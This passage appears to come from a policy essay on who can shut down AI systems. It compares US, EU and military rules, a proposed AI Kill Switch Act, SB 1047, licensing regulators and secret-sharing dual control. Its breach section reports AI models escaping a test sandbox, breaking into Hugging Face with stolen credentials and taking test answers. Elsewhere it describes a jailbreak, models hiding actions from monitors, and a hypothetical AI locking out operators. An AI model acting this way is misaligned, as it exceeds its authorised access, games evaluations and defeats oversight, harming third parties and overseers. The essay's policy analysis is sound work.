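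In a hypothetical case, a federal agency buys a hosted AI system to score disability claims from 0 to 100. A caseworker receives a draft refusal for every claim that scores below 40 and nearly always signs it. In the fifth month, after an update, the system starts giving low scores to people whose doctors send handwritten notes.

The agency's monitoring staff should detect the fault, though appeals may reveal it sooner. The memo assigns the decision to stop to "the agency". In practice, the decision may fall to the official who accepted the risk at the start. The memo encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the program's results for that role. That person knows what a shutdown would do to claimants but may also have promised faster decisions. The chief AI officer oversees compliance and can revoke a waiver, which amounts to ordering a stop if the system cannot meet the restored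 requirement. The agency can also give one named person the power to suspend a system immediately, as Nextgov's commentator wanted, but the memo does not require this.

Agency staff can carry out the shutdown by no longer sending claims to the vendor. Nobody has a specific duty to verify that the system is out of use, though a careful agency would check its network records and look for old scores waiting in caseworkers' queues. The agency then reviews its own failure. OMB can ask for the records, and an inspector general or GAO can audit them, but neither auditor can order the system off. Once the agency is satisfied that it complies again, it can switch the system back on without anyone else's consent.

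The vendor could also end the service, because it hosts the model. M-25-21 neither grants nor removes that right, and only suggests that agencies consider contract terms to prevent dependence on one vendor. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration's new contract rules for AI were due to take effect on October 19. Those rules may settle more of this question for the purchases they cover.

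### How the EU divides the power

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, gives the builder (the "provider"), the operator (the "deployer") and an outside authority separate duties to stop a dangerous system. AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits counts as high-risk under the Act.

These duties do not yet apply to such a system. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery. High-risk systems already on the market can have longer, and those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Until the duties begin, a data protection authority can limit or ban the processing of personal data under the EU's older general privacy law, which could halt a scoring system if the processing broke that law.

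Once the postponed rules apply, a shutdown could start in any of three ways:

- Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, whichever is appropriate. It must also tell the deployers.
- Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale.
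- Under Article 79, that authority can investigate a risky system and order the responsible company or agency to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the order has no adequate effect, the authority can itself restrict or prohibit the system.

Under the EU AI Act, the deployer's duty begins when it has reason to suspect a risk, even without proof. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Article 14 requires the provider, which builds the system, to design it so that those people can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

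Any of the three can begin the process of stopping a system, so the EU arrangement resembles the "either may act" rule in the economic model. That rule works best when the holders judge independently, but the three may well rely on the same evidence. For a benefits system, the provider normally assesses its own compliance with the Act's requirements, without an outside testing body, and the deployer may know little beyond the provider's instructions.

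The authority is also the slowest of the three. After investigating, it can give the company or agency up to 15 working days to act. If the disability system wrongly refused 40 people a day, it could wrongly refuse another 600 in that time. The benefits agency's own duty to suspend the system therefore matters most to claimants in the first days.

The Act offers little protection against wrongful stops. A provider can rely on Article 20 to disable a system only if it has grounds under the Act. But the Act does not guarantee an agency continued service after a dispute over fees, so that protection would have to come from the contract.

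### Six steps under two sets of rules

The table shows how both sets of rules apply to the disability system. The European column covers the rules as they apply from December 2027 to a new system supplied by a company.

| Step | US civilian agency | European benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The agency's monitoring staff, helped by appeals | The agency's overseers and the company's required monitoring |
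| Decide | The agency, through an official it chooses | The agency, the company or the market surveillance authority |
| Execute | Agency staff stop sending claims | Agency staff interrupt the system, or the company disables it |
| Verify | Nobody named | Nobody named, though the authority can demand evidence |
| Review | The agency, with possible outside audits | The company investigates serious incidents, and the authority can investigate too |
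| Restore | The agency, once it complies | The agency and company, subject to any order by the authority |

In the American column, almost everyone answers to one agency head: the benefits director, the chief AI officer, the independent reviewer and, if the agency built the system itself, the builders. OMB is outside the agency, but it and the agency head usually both answer to the president, whose administration may have made the savings a priority. Robodebt's in-house lawyers were in a similar position.

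The European authority must by law act independently and without bias, so it is closer to a full overseer, although the national government designates, funds and staffs it. The other two roles, provider and deployer, can fall to the same body. An agency that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name is legally both, even if a contractor wrote all the code. One minister would then be responsible for both duties. Each country also decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, so an agency may face no fine where a company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

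Neither system requires two people to agree before a stop, which suits a benefits agency whose human staff can take over. The EU does normally require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a street camera, before anyone acts on it. This requirement applies to using the AI's answer, where a delay usually protects the person the system has picked out.

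### Weapons and national security

The EU Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. If an agency also used that system for ordinary policing, the Act could apply to that use. M-25-21 also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from its minimum safeguards.

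The main policy for American weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request further instructions from the operator.

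The directive does not guarantee that a person can stop every attack. It has a separate category, "operator-supervised" weapons, for systems that let an operator intervene before they cause unacceptable damage, but it also covers autonomous weapons without that feature. For instance, a drone that loses its radio link might be impossible to recall, so its built-in limits on time and area would matter more than an off switch at headquarters.

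Starting to use an autonomous weapon takes more people than switching it off. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. Two of the officials take part in both reviews. A substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets requires another round of review. An operator can deactivate a function without these officials' approval, but still has to follow orders. Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including some supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

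The vendor has no role in this process. Even the working group that advises the reviewers consists only of government employees and serving troops. Yet the reviewers, testers and commanders all ultimately answer to the secretary of defense, as does the independent test office, which Secretary Pete Hegseth cut in 2025.

President Trump further restricted vendors on June 5, 2026. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their missions depend on. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can make exceptions for up to a year at a time.

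The order covers a vendor's ability to shut a system down as well as its authority to do so, so a promise never to use a remote switch would not be enough. This protects the armed forces well against a supplier that wants to interfere in a war. But a builder that discovers a dangerous fault cannot suspend the system, even for an hour while it calls the Pentagon. It has to persuade the government to act, and the order creates no emergency channel for such a warning.

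The same order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, warned of disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 rules on deactivation may have changed since then. Part of the wider policy will stay secret because the order calls for a classified annex. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would put the review process and a means of termination into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

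### Have these rules stopped anything?

There is no well-documented case of a US agency shutting down a high-impact AI system because it failed to meet M-25-21. Some agencies may have done so quietly. Agencies must publish their waivers and their decisions that a listed use is not high-impact, but the memo does not require them to give public notice when they discontinue a system. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not win a case simply by showing that an agency had ignored it.

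The Social Security Administration dropped an anti-fraud check in 2025. The memo presumes such uses to be high-impact, but public accounts of the decision don't credit the memo. Federal agencies cut off Claude in 2026 because the president ordered them to, so neither case is evidence that the safeguards work.

Military decisions are even harder to trace. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the senior reviews have blocked many weapons or none.

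The clearest European case predates the AI Act. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from different agencies and pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil-society groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court objected that the government had kept the risk model secret, which left people unable to check why the system had picked them out. It did not have to decide how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged. The government stopped using the system and did not appeal.

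## Proposals for independent shutdown authority

Under current US rules, a civilian agency that runs a faulty AI system decides for itself whether to stop it. Several proposals would give someone outside the agency that decision or a part in it. Most focus on frontier models, but government agencies use those models too, so a shutdown order could affect a benefits office as well as private customers. In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models offline without any law designed for the purpose.

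### A shutdown by letter

On June 12, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". The company had seen a demonstration in which someone used the jailbreak to find a few minor software flaws, and said other public models could find them without one.

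The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. Officials had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but had never sent one this broad.

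Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks before the order. On June 26 the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The following week it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose them.

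Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a wrongful stop, because Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor and the government's evidence is secret. The secrecy encouraged speculation, mentioned in Just Security, that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Whatever their motive, they obtained promises about future models while the company's two best products were under restriction. Hold-up is usually a worry about vendors, but a government can also use its power to shut down a product to gain concessions.

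Anthropic did not object to the power itself. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used the episode to argue for a new law. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) complained that Washington had improvised with a trade rule that left no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

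### The Hugging Face breach

Lieu's main example was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced the models' usual refusals and turned off the filters that block dangerous requests from the public, because it wanted to see the most they could do. OpenAI (2026) describes what happened:

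1. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal server.
2. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software. They used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.
4. They broke into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws, and took the answers from its live database.
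5. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it on the company's servers.

OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion when the two teams made contact. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype afterwards.

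OpenAI had the power to stop this test, but it failed to contain the models and did not detect their escape in time to protect Hugging Face. A government official with the power to order a shutdown would not have known about the escape any sooner.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on July 21. Two days later, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917. Lieu's copy of the bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated July 13, so the sponsors had drafted it before OpenAI's disclosure. The breach gave them a reason to act quickly and a compelling example, but it did not shape the bill's wording.

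The bill separates the ability to shut down a system from the authority to order a shutdown. The company must be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system. The secretary of homeland security can order any of these measures, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks and essential services. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. The bill does not prohibit the company from acting first.

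An order is possible only after a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal nobody gave it, changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

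Three of the four require no actual harm, so the secretary could act early in some cases. But a strong suspicion that a model is about to cause a disaster would not be enough. Lieu's article says the power covers any model that "poses a catastrophic risk", which is broader than the text.

A company must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. If the secretary issues an order, the company must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security must verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical data. This is a clear improvement on the current rules for civilian agencies, which assign nobody to verify a shutdown. The secretary must also report the order to Congress.

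The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The order stays in force in the meantime. A company earning $10 billion a year from its models would lose about $190 million in revenue if it shut them all down for those seven days. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

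Violations of the Act carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher penalty is severe for a company that barely meets the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, which is about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in over $20 million a day, so the fines for defying a complete shutdown could be smaller than the sales it would lose by obeying. The government would then have to rely on the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

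The bill sets no end date for an order and no test that a model must pass to return. A company that needs three months to repair a fault will have missed the deadlines to seek reconsideration and to go to court, and must then rely on the secretary to change course. Commerce restored Mythos 5 in phases, which at least gave some customers access before others. A statute could require the secretary to renew an order every few weeks and give new reasons each time.

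### Why the Act might have missed the breach

An event does not count as a covered incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without this exception, companies would have less reason to run tests that deliberately provoke models into deceiving monitors or resisting shutdown, because they would have to file a report each time a model did so.

The Hugging Face breach began during a test, so CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that the bill excludes the kind of incident that alarmed its supporters. The bill's text is less clear. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the test was still going on. Congress could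 remove the doubt by limiting the exception to events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

Coverage is a second problem. The Act applies to an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only if the company offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach involved an unreleased model. Even a released model might not be covered at first. If "such technology" means one particular model, a model that went on sale in March 2026 would not qualify until 2027 at the earliest, because it earned nothing in 2025. Its maker might have replaced it by then.

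Homeland Security could probably solve this by counting a company's whole family of models as one technology. The bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year. This flexibility is useful in a field that changes quickly, but it also lets the official who issues the orders decide which companies the orders can cover.

### The Act applied to government systems

The drafters were thinking of companies with many customers. Government systems fit the Act unevenly, and much depends on how an agency gets its software:

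| Government system | Would the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Frontier model hosted by a large company | Probably, if the model meets the revenue test |
| Small vendor's tool built on such a model | The model's supplier probably, the small vendor probably not |
| Fixed copy on the government's own network | Unclear |
| System built in-house | Apparently not |
| Fixed formula, such as Robodebt | No |

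An in-house system appears to fall outside the Act because the agency neither sells it nor offers it to third parties. Few agencies would spend $100 million on computing power to develop one anyway. The Act would therefore add no outside check where the government both builds and operates a system, with no commercial supplier that might object.

The Pentagon runs fixed copies of Claude without any connection that Anthropic could use to stop them, and the president's order of June 5 requires national security agencies to allow no supplier such a connection. The Kill Switch Act has no exception for military or intelligence systems. If Homeland Security read it to cover copies that a company had delivered to the armed forces, the company would need a switch that the president's order forbids. An act of Congress would override the order, but a sensible rule would leave the switch for those copies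 with the government and require the supplier only to report faults.

Even for a hosted system, the damage threshold is high. If a benefits system wrongly refused 40 people a day, at a cost of $12,000 to each applicant, the damage would take about seven months to reach $100 million. Homeland Security would also have to accept that unpaid benefits are "economic damages", a term the bill does not define. If the agency had deliberately set the system to refuse more claims, the system's conduct would not be unintended, so the secretary could not act on this ground, no matter how many people were harmed.

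The proposal's greatest weakness is that the homeland security secretary serves the president, as do the two officials the secretary must consult. If the administration had promised savings from a benefits system, all three would have a reason to leave it running. Homeland Security might even operate the system. Robodebt's lawyers and the Pentagon's test office were in a similar position, and neither stopped the people above them. The secretary would be independent of the builder but would not provide independent oversight of the government's own AI.

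The same loyalty could lead to wrongful stops. Many states run benefits systems on software that companies host, and the secretary could order a company to suspend a single account. An administration could use a real but minor incident to cut off a state governed by its opponents. It would first have to identify a covered incident, and a court could review the order, but people applying for benefits in that state would have to wait in the meantime. The bill lets the company challenge an order but does not mention its customers.

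### Critics and replies

Opposition to the bill began within days. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Ibrahim (2026) predicted that the bill would slow innovation and seriously harm competition and security. The worry about competition is weaker than it may look, because the current text exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their models. If anything, the Act would burden the market leaders rather than their challengers. Homeland Security must also consider the burden on small businesses when it revises the definitions.

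Ibrahim's other claim, that the bill will not stop a rogue AI, is harder to dismiss. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, opens with an AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out the people trying to stop it. A company in that position cannot obey a shutdown order, however large the fine. The bill requires companies to maintain a working shutdown capability, but its standards for shutting a system down are voluntary. Requiring companies to rehearse a shutdown, perhaps with a team playing the part of a hostile model, would address the objection more directly than raising the fine.

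A company also cannot switch off copies it does not control, such as those made from stolen or published weights. Under the bill, Homeland Security would consider how a company releases its weights when deciding whether to cover it, but an order to the original developer would not shut down copies that other people run.

CyberScoop mainly objects that a mandatory switch gives attackers a target. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. CyberScoop accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since the chip endangered private messages, while an off switch endangers a service people rely on.

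The objection has less force for hosted models, which run on the company's own computers. The company can already turn them off, and so can an attacker who gains control of those computers. The bill also does not let the government shut a model down directly, because the secretary has to send an order to the company. The danger would grow if companies built remote switches into software running inside a power station or a benefits office. In those cases, an agency would do better to hold the switch itself.

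CyberScoop also expects foreign governments to avoid American AI if Washington can shut it off. They have had reason to worry since June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the two models weakened the cyber defences of US allies. A statute with stated grounds and a right of appeal might worry them a little less than an unexplained letter at the end of a working day. But the risk of a shutdown would remain, and the Commerce Department would keep its export powers unless Congress limited them.

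Lieu answers most critics by saying that the response is "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when nothing less will do. The text is less strict than that. It says an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which leaves room for judgement. When Homeland Security writes its rules, it must consider a fuller range of measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one function or moving users to an earlier version, as well as the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It could consider these measures and adopt none of them, so Congress would have to make the range binding for the law to match Lieu's description.

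Lieu also compares the power with recalls of contaminated food, dangerous toys and faulty cars. The comparison supports giving a public body final authority over a private product. But food inspectors can test a sample for bacteria, while CISA would have to establish that a model had concealed an intention, and researchers have no settled method for doing that. The bill lets Homeland Security demand documents and testimony but provides no money for specialists. Without specialists, the secretary would have to rely on the company's explanation or guess.

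*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that kill switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when its use is justified. The Kill Switch Act names the person who decides, but its answers to the other two questions depend heavily on rules that Homeland Security has yet to write.

Lieu cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. This supports the less disputed half of the bill, the duty on companies, but it doesn't show which official the voters would trust to order a shutdown.

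At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their prospects may improve, because Democrats will control the new House and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post in their leadership. Broadband Breakfast also describes a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would bar states from adding certain duties for AI developers, such as outside audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that give people more protection. Lieu has said he would reject any bill that prevented states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

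### California's earlier attempt

Proposals to require an off switch predate the summer of 2026. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut it down fully and write a plan describing when the developer would do so. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

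SB 1047 would have left the immediate shutdown decision with the developer. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a court for an order, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. This would have protected developers from hasty or political shutdowns but made the state's response slower. Outside auditors would have checked each year whether the developer followed the law. "Full shutdown" covered only copies under the developer's control, so a developer that published its weights would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded.

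Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than their use, so a small model making important decisions could go unregulated while a large one doing harmless work was covered. The Kill Switch Act has the same $100 million test and the same weakness. A small model that wrongly cuts off home care can harm patients more than a frontier model that drafts letters. In 2025 California passed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to build an off switch.

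### Data centres, regulators and private inspectors

A government can also bypass the developer and have the computers running the system shut down. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to be able to cut off a customer's models, and a British parliamentary amendment on data-centre shutdowns takes a similar approach. An order to a data centre does not depend on the developer's honesty or cooperation. It can also stop a stolen or downloaded copy, if somebody can find out where it is running.

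One drawback of shutting down a model at its data centre is that a data centre serves many customers. Switching off the whole building could cut off a hospital's access to its records, so the operator needs to know which machines to disconnect. The model may also run in another country. If a British agency used a model that ran in Virginia, an order to British data centres would not stop it, though the agency could still stop sending it cases.

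The campaign group ControlAI wants an independent regulator. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan co-written by the group's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, would require licences for large training runs and for the data centres that can carry them out. Under the Kill Switch Act, a model keeps running until the secretary orders a stop. A regulator that issues temporary licences can instead stop a model by declining to renew its licence, and the company has to show that the model is safe. But an understaffed regulator could halt safe systems by falling behind on renewals.

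A permanent regulator could hire engineers and learn from one incident to the next, which a cabinet secretary with many other duties could not do personally. The companies it licensed could still capture it, and it would need protection from the government that ran some of the systems. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created as an independent agency. Fixed terms may therefore offer less protection than they appear to, unless the courts enforce them.

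In 2025, Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards and audit AI developers. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people did with their models. A private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its standards, and the commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

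Private bodies could pay salaries closer to those of AI companies, which might solve much of the shortage of expertise. They would also be more independent of the president than a cabinet secretary is. But developers could choose the body that inspected them, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, so the scheme would need similar safeguards against leniency. The larger problem for a shutdown is that Ball's bodies have no power to order one. Losing protection from lawsuits gives a company a reason to stop, but it may not do so for months.

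The four designs divide the six steps of a shutdown differently. The third column describes a licensing regulator in general terms because the details would depend on the law that created it.

| Step | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 | Licensing regulator | Ball's private bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Company, which reports within 15 days | Company, which reports within 72 hours | Company and the regulator's inspectors | Company and the private body's auditors |
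| Decide | Company or homeland security secretary | Company, or a court if the state sues | Company or regulator | Company |
| Execute | Company | Company or data centre | Company or data centre | Company |
| Verify | Homeland Security | Outside auditor, once a year | Regulator | Private body |
| Review | Secretary, then a court, with a report to Congress | Attorney general and courts | Regulator, then courts | Private body, under a government commission |
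| Restore | No procedure | Company | Regulator, with a new licence | Company, which may need a new certificate |

Under all four proposals, the company is usually the first to learn of a problem. None gives people harmed by a system a formal way to start a shutdown, though they often provide a benefits agency's most useful warnings. A regulator could add such a process fairly cheaply by requiring an inquiry whenever, for instance, legal-aid groups reported 50 similar wrongful refusals within a month.

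### Requiring two approvals to run a model

Laws and fines work only if the person operating the system complies. Under technical dual control, the system itself would prevent a model from running unless two or more parties approved.

One method is to encrypt the model's weights and divide the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to give several people shares of a secret so that a chosen number of them can recover it together. Suppose the secret key is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The system picks a random number, say 7, and uses the straight line

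y = 42 + 7x

The agency receives the line's value where x is 1, which is 49. The overseer receives the value where x is 2, which is 56, and the builder receives the value where x is 3, which is 63. Any two of these points determine the line, and the key is its value where x is 0, which is 42. For example, the agency and the overseer can work out that the line rises by 7 at each step and subtract 7 from 49. Someone with only one point could draw a line through it to any key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

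However, whoever recovers the key can keep it, and a model that is already running has its weights in memory. Withholding a share would prevent the next start but wouldn't stop the current run. The system therefore also needs sealed hardware that never reveals the key, and permission that expires. For example, the hardware could run the model for 24 hours at a time and continue only if both holders had signed a new permit. If one holder refused at a random moment, the model would run for another 12 hours on average. Hourly permits would cut the average to half an hour, but a two-hour network failure at either holder's office could then stop a healthy system.

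The rule for running a model also determines who can stop it. If two key holders must both approve a run, either can stop it by refusing. A vendor with one of the keys could therefore stop the system during a dispute over fees. If a run instead needs approval from any two of the agency, the overseer and the vendor, no single holder can stop it. The agency and the overseer can then keep the system running without the vendor, or stop it by both refusing. This two-of-three rule is probably safer for a benefits system with a weak fallback.

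In the armed forces, giving the vendor even a one-third share of shutdown authority might violate the June 5 order, because the vendor could help disable the system. In that case, all the holders would have to be government bodies. These might all answer to the same president, which would weaken the protection, as it did in Mesa County, where the staff answered to the clerk.

Most of the technology needed for independent shutdown authority already exists. Organisations have long protected important keys with secret sharing, which splits a key among several holders. Some commercial AI chips can run software in a sealed area and prove to an outsider which program they have loaded. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights. That protects against theft by one employee, but both people work for the builder. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute,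 have proposed chips that would stop working without a renewed licence. There is no well-known case of a government AI system that needs an outside overseer's approval to keep running.

The hardware would also have to withstand attacks by the model. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in ordinary software. Keeping each share on a separate device that the model cannot reach would make a similar attack harder, but it would not help if an unencrypted copy of the model had already left the sealed hardware.

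A civilian agency could start with something simpler than special chips, such as a gateway on its own network that handles all its cases. The gateway would close unless both the benefits director and an outside overseer renewed its permit each day. If either let the permit lapse, new cases would go to human staff. Closing the gateway would keep the model's answers out of the agency's decisions, though the vendor could still run the model for other customers.
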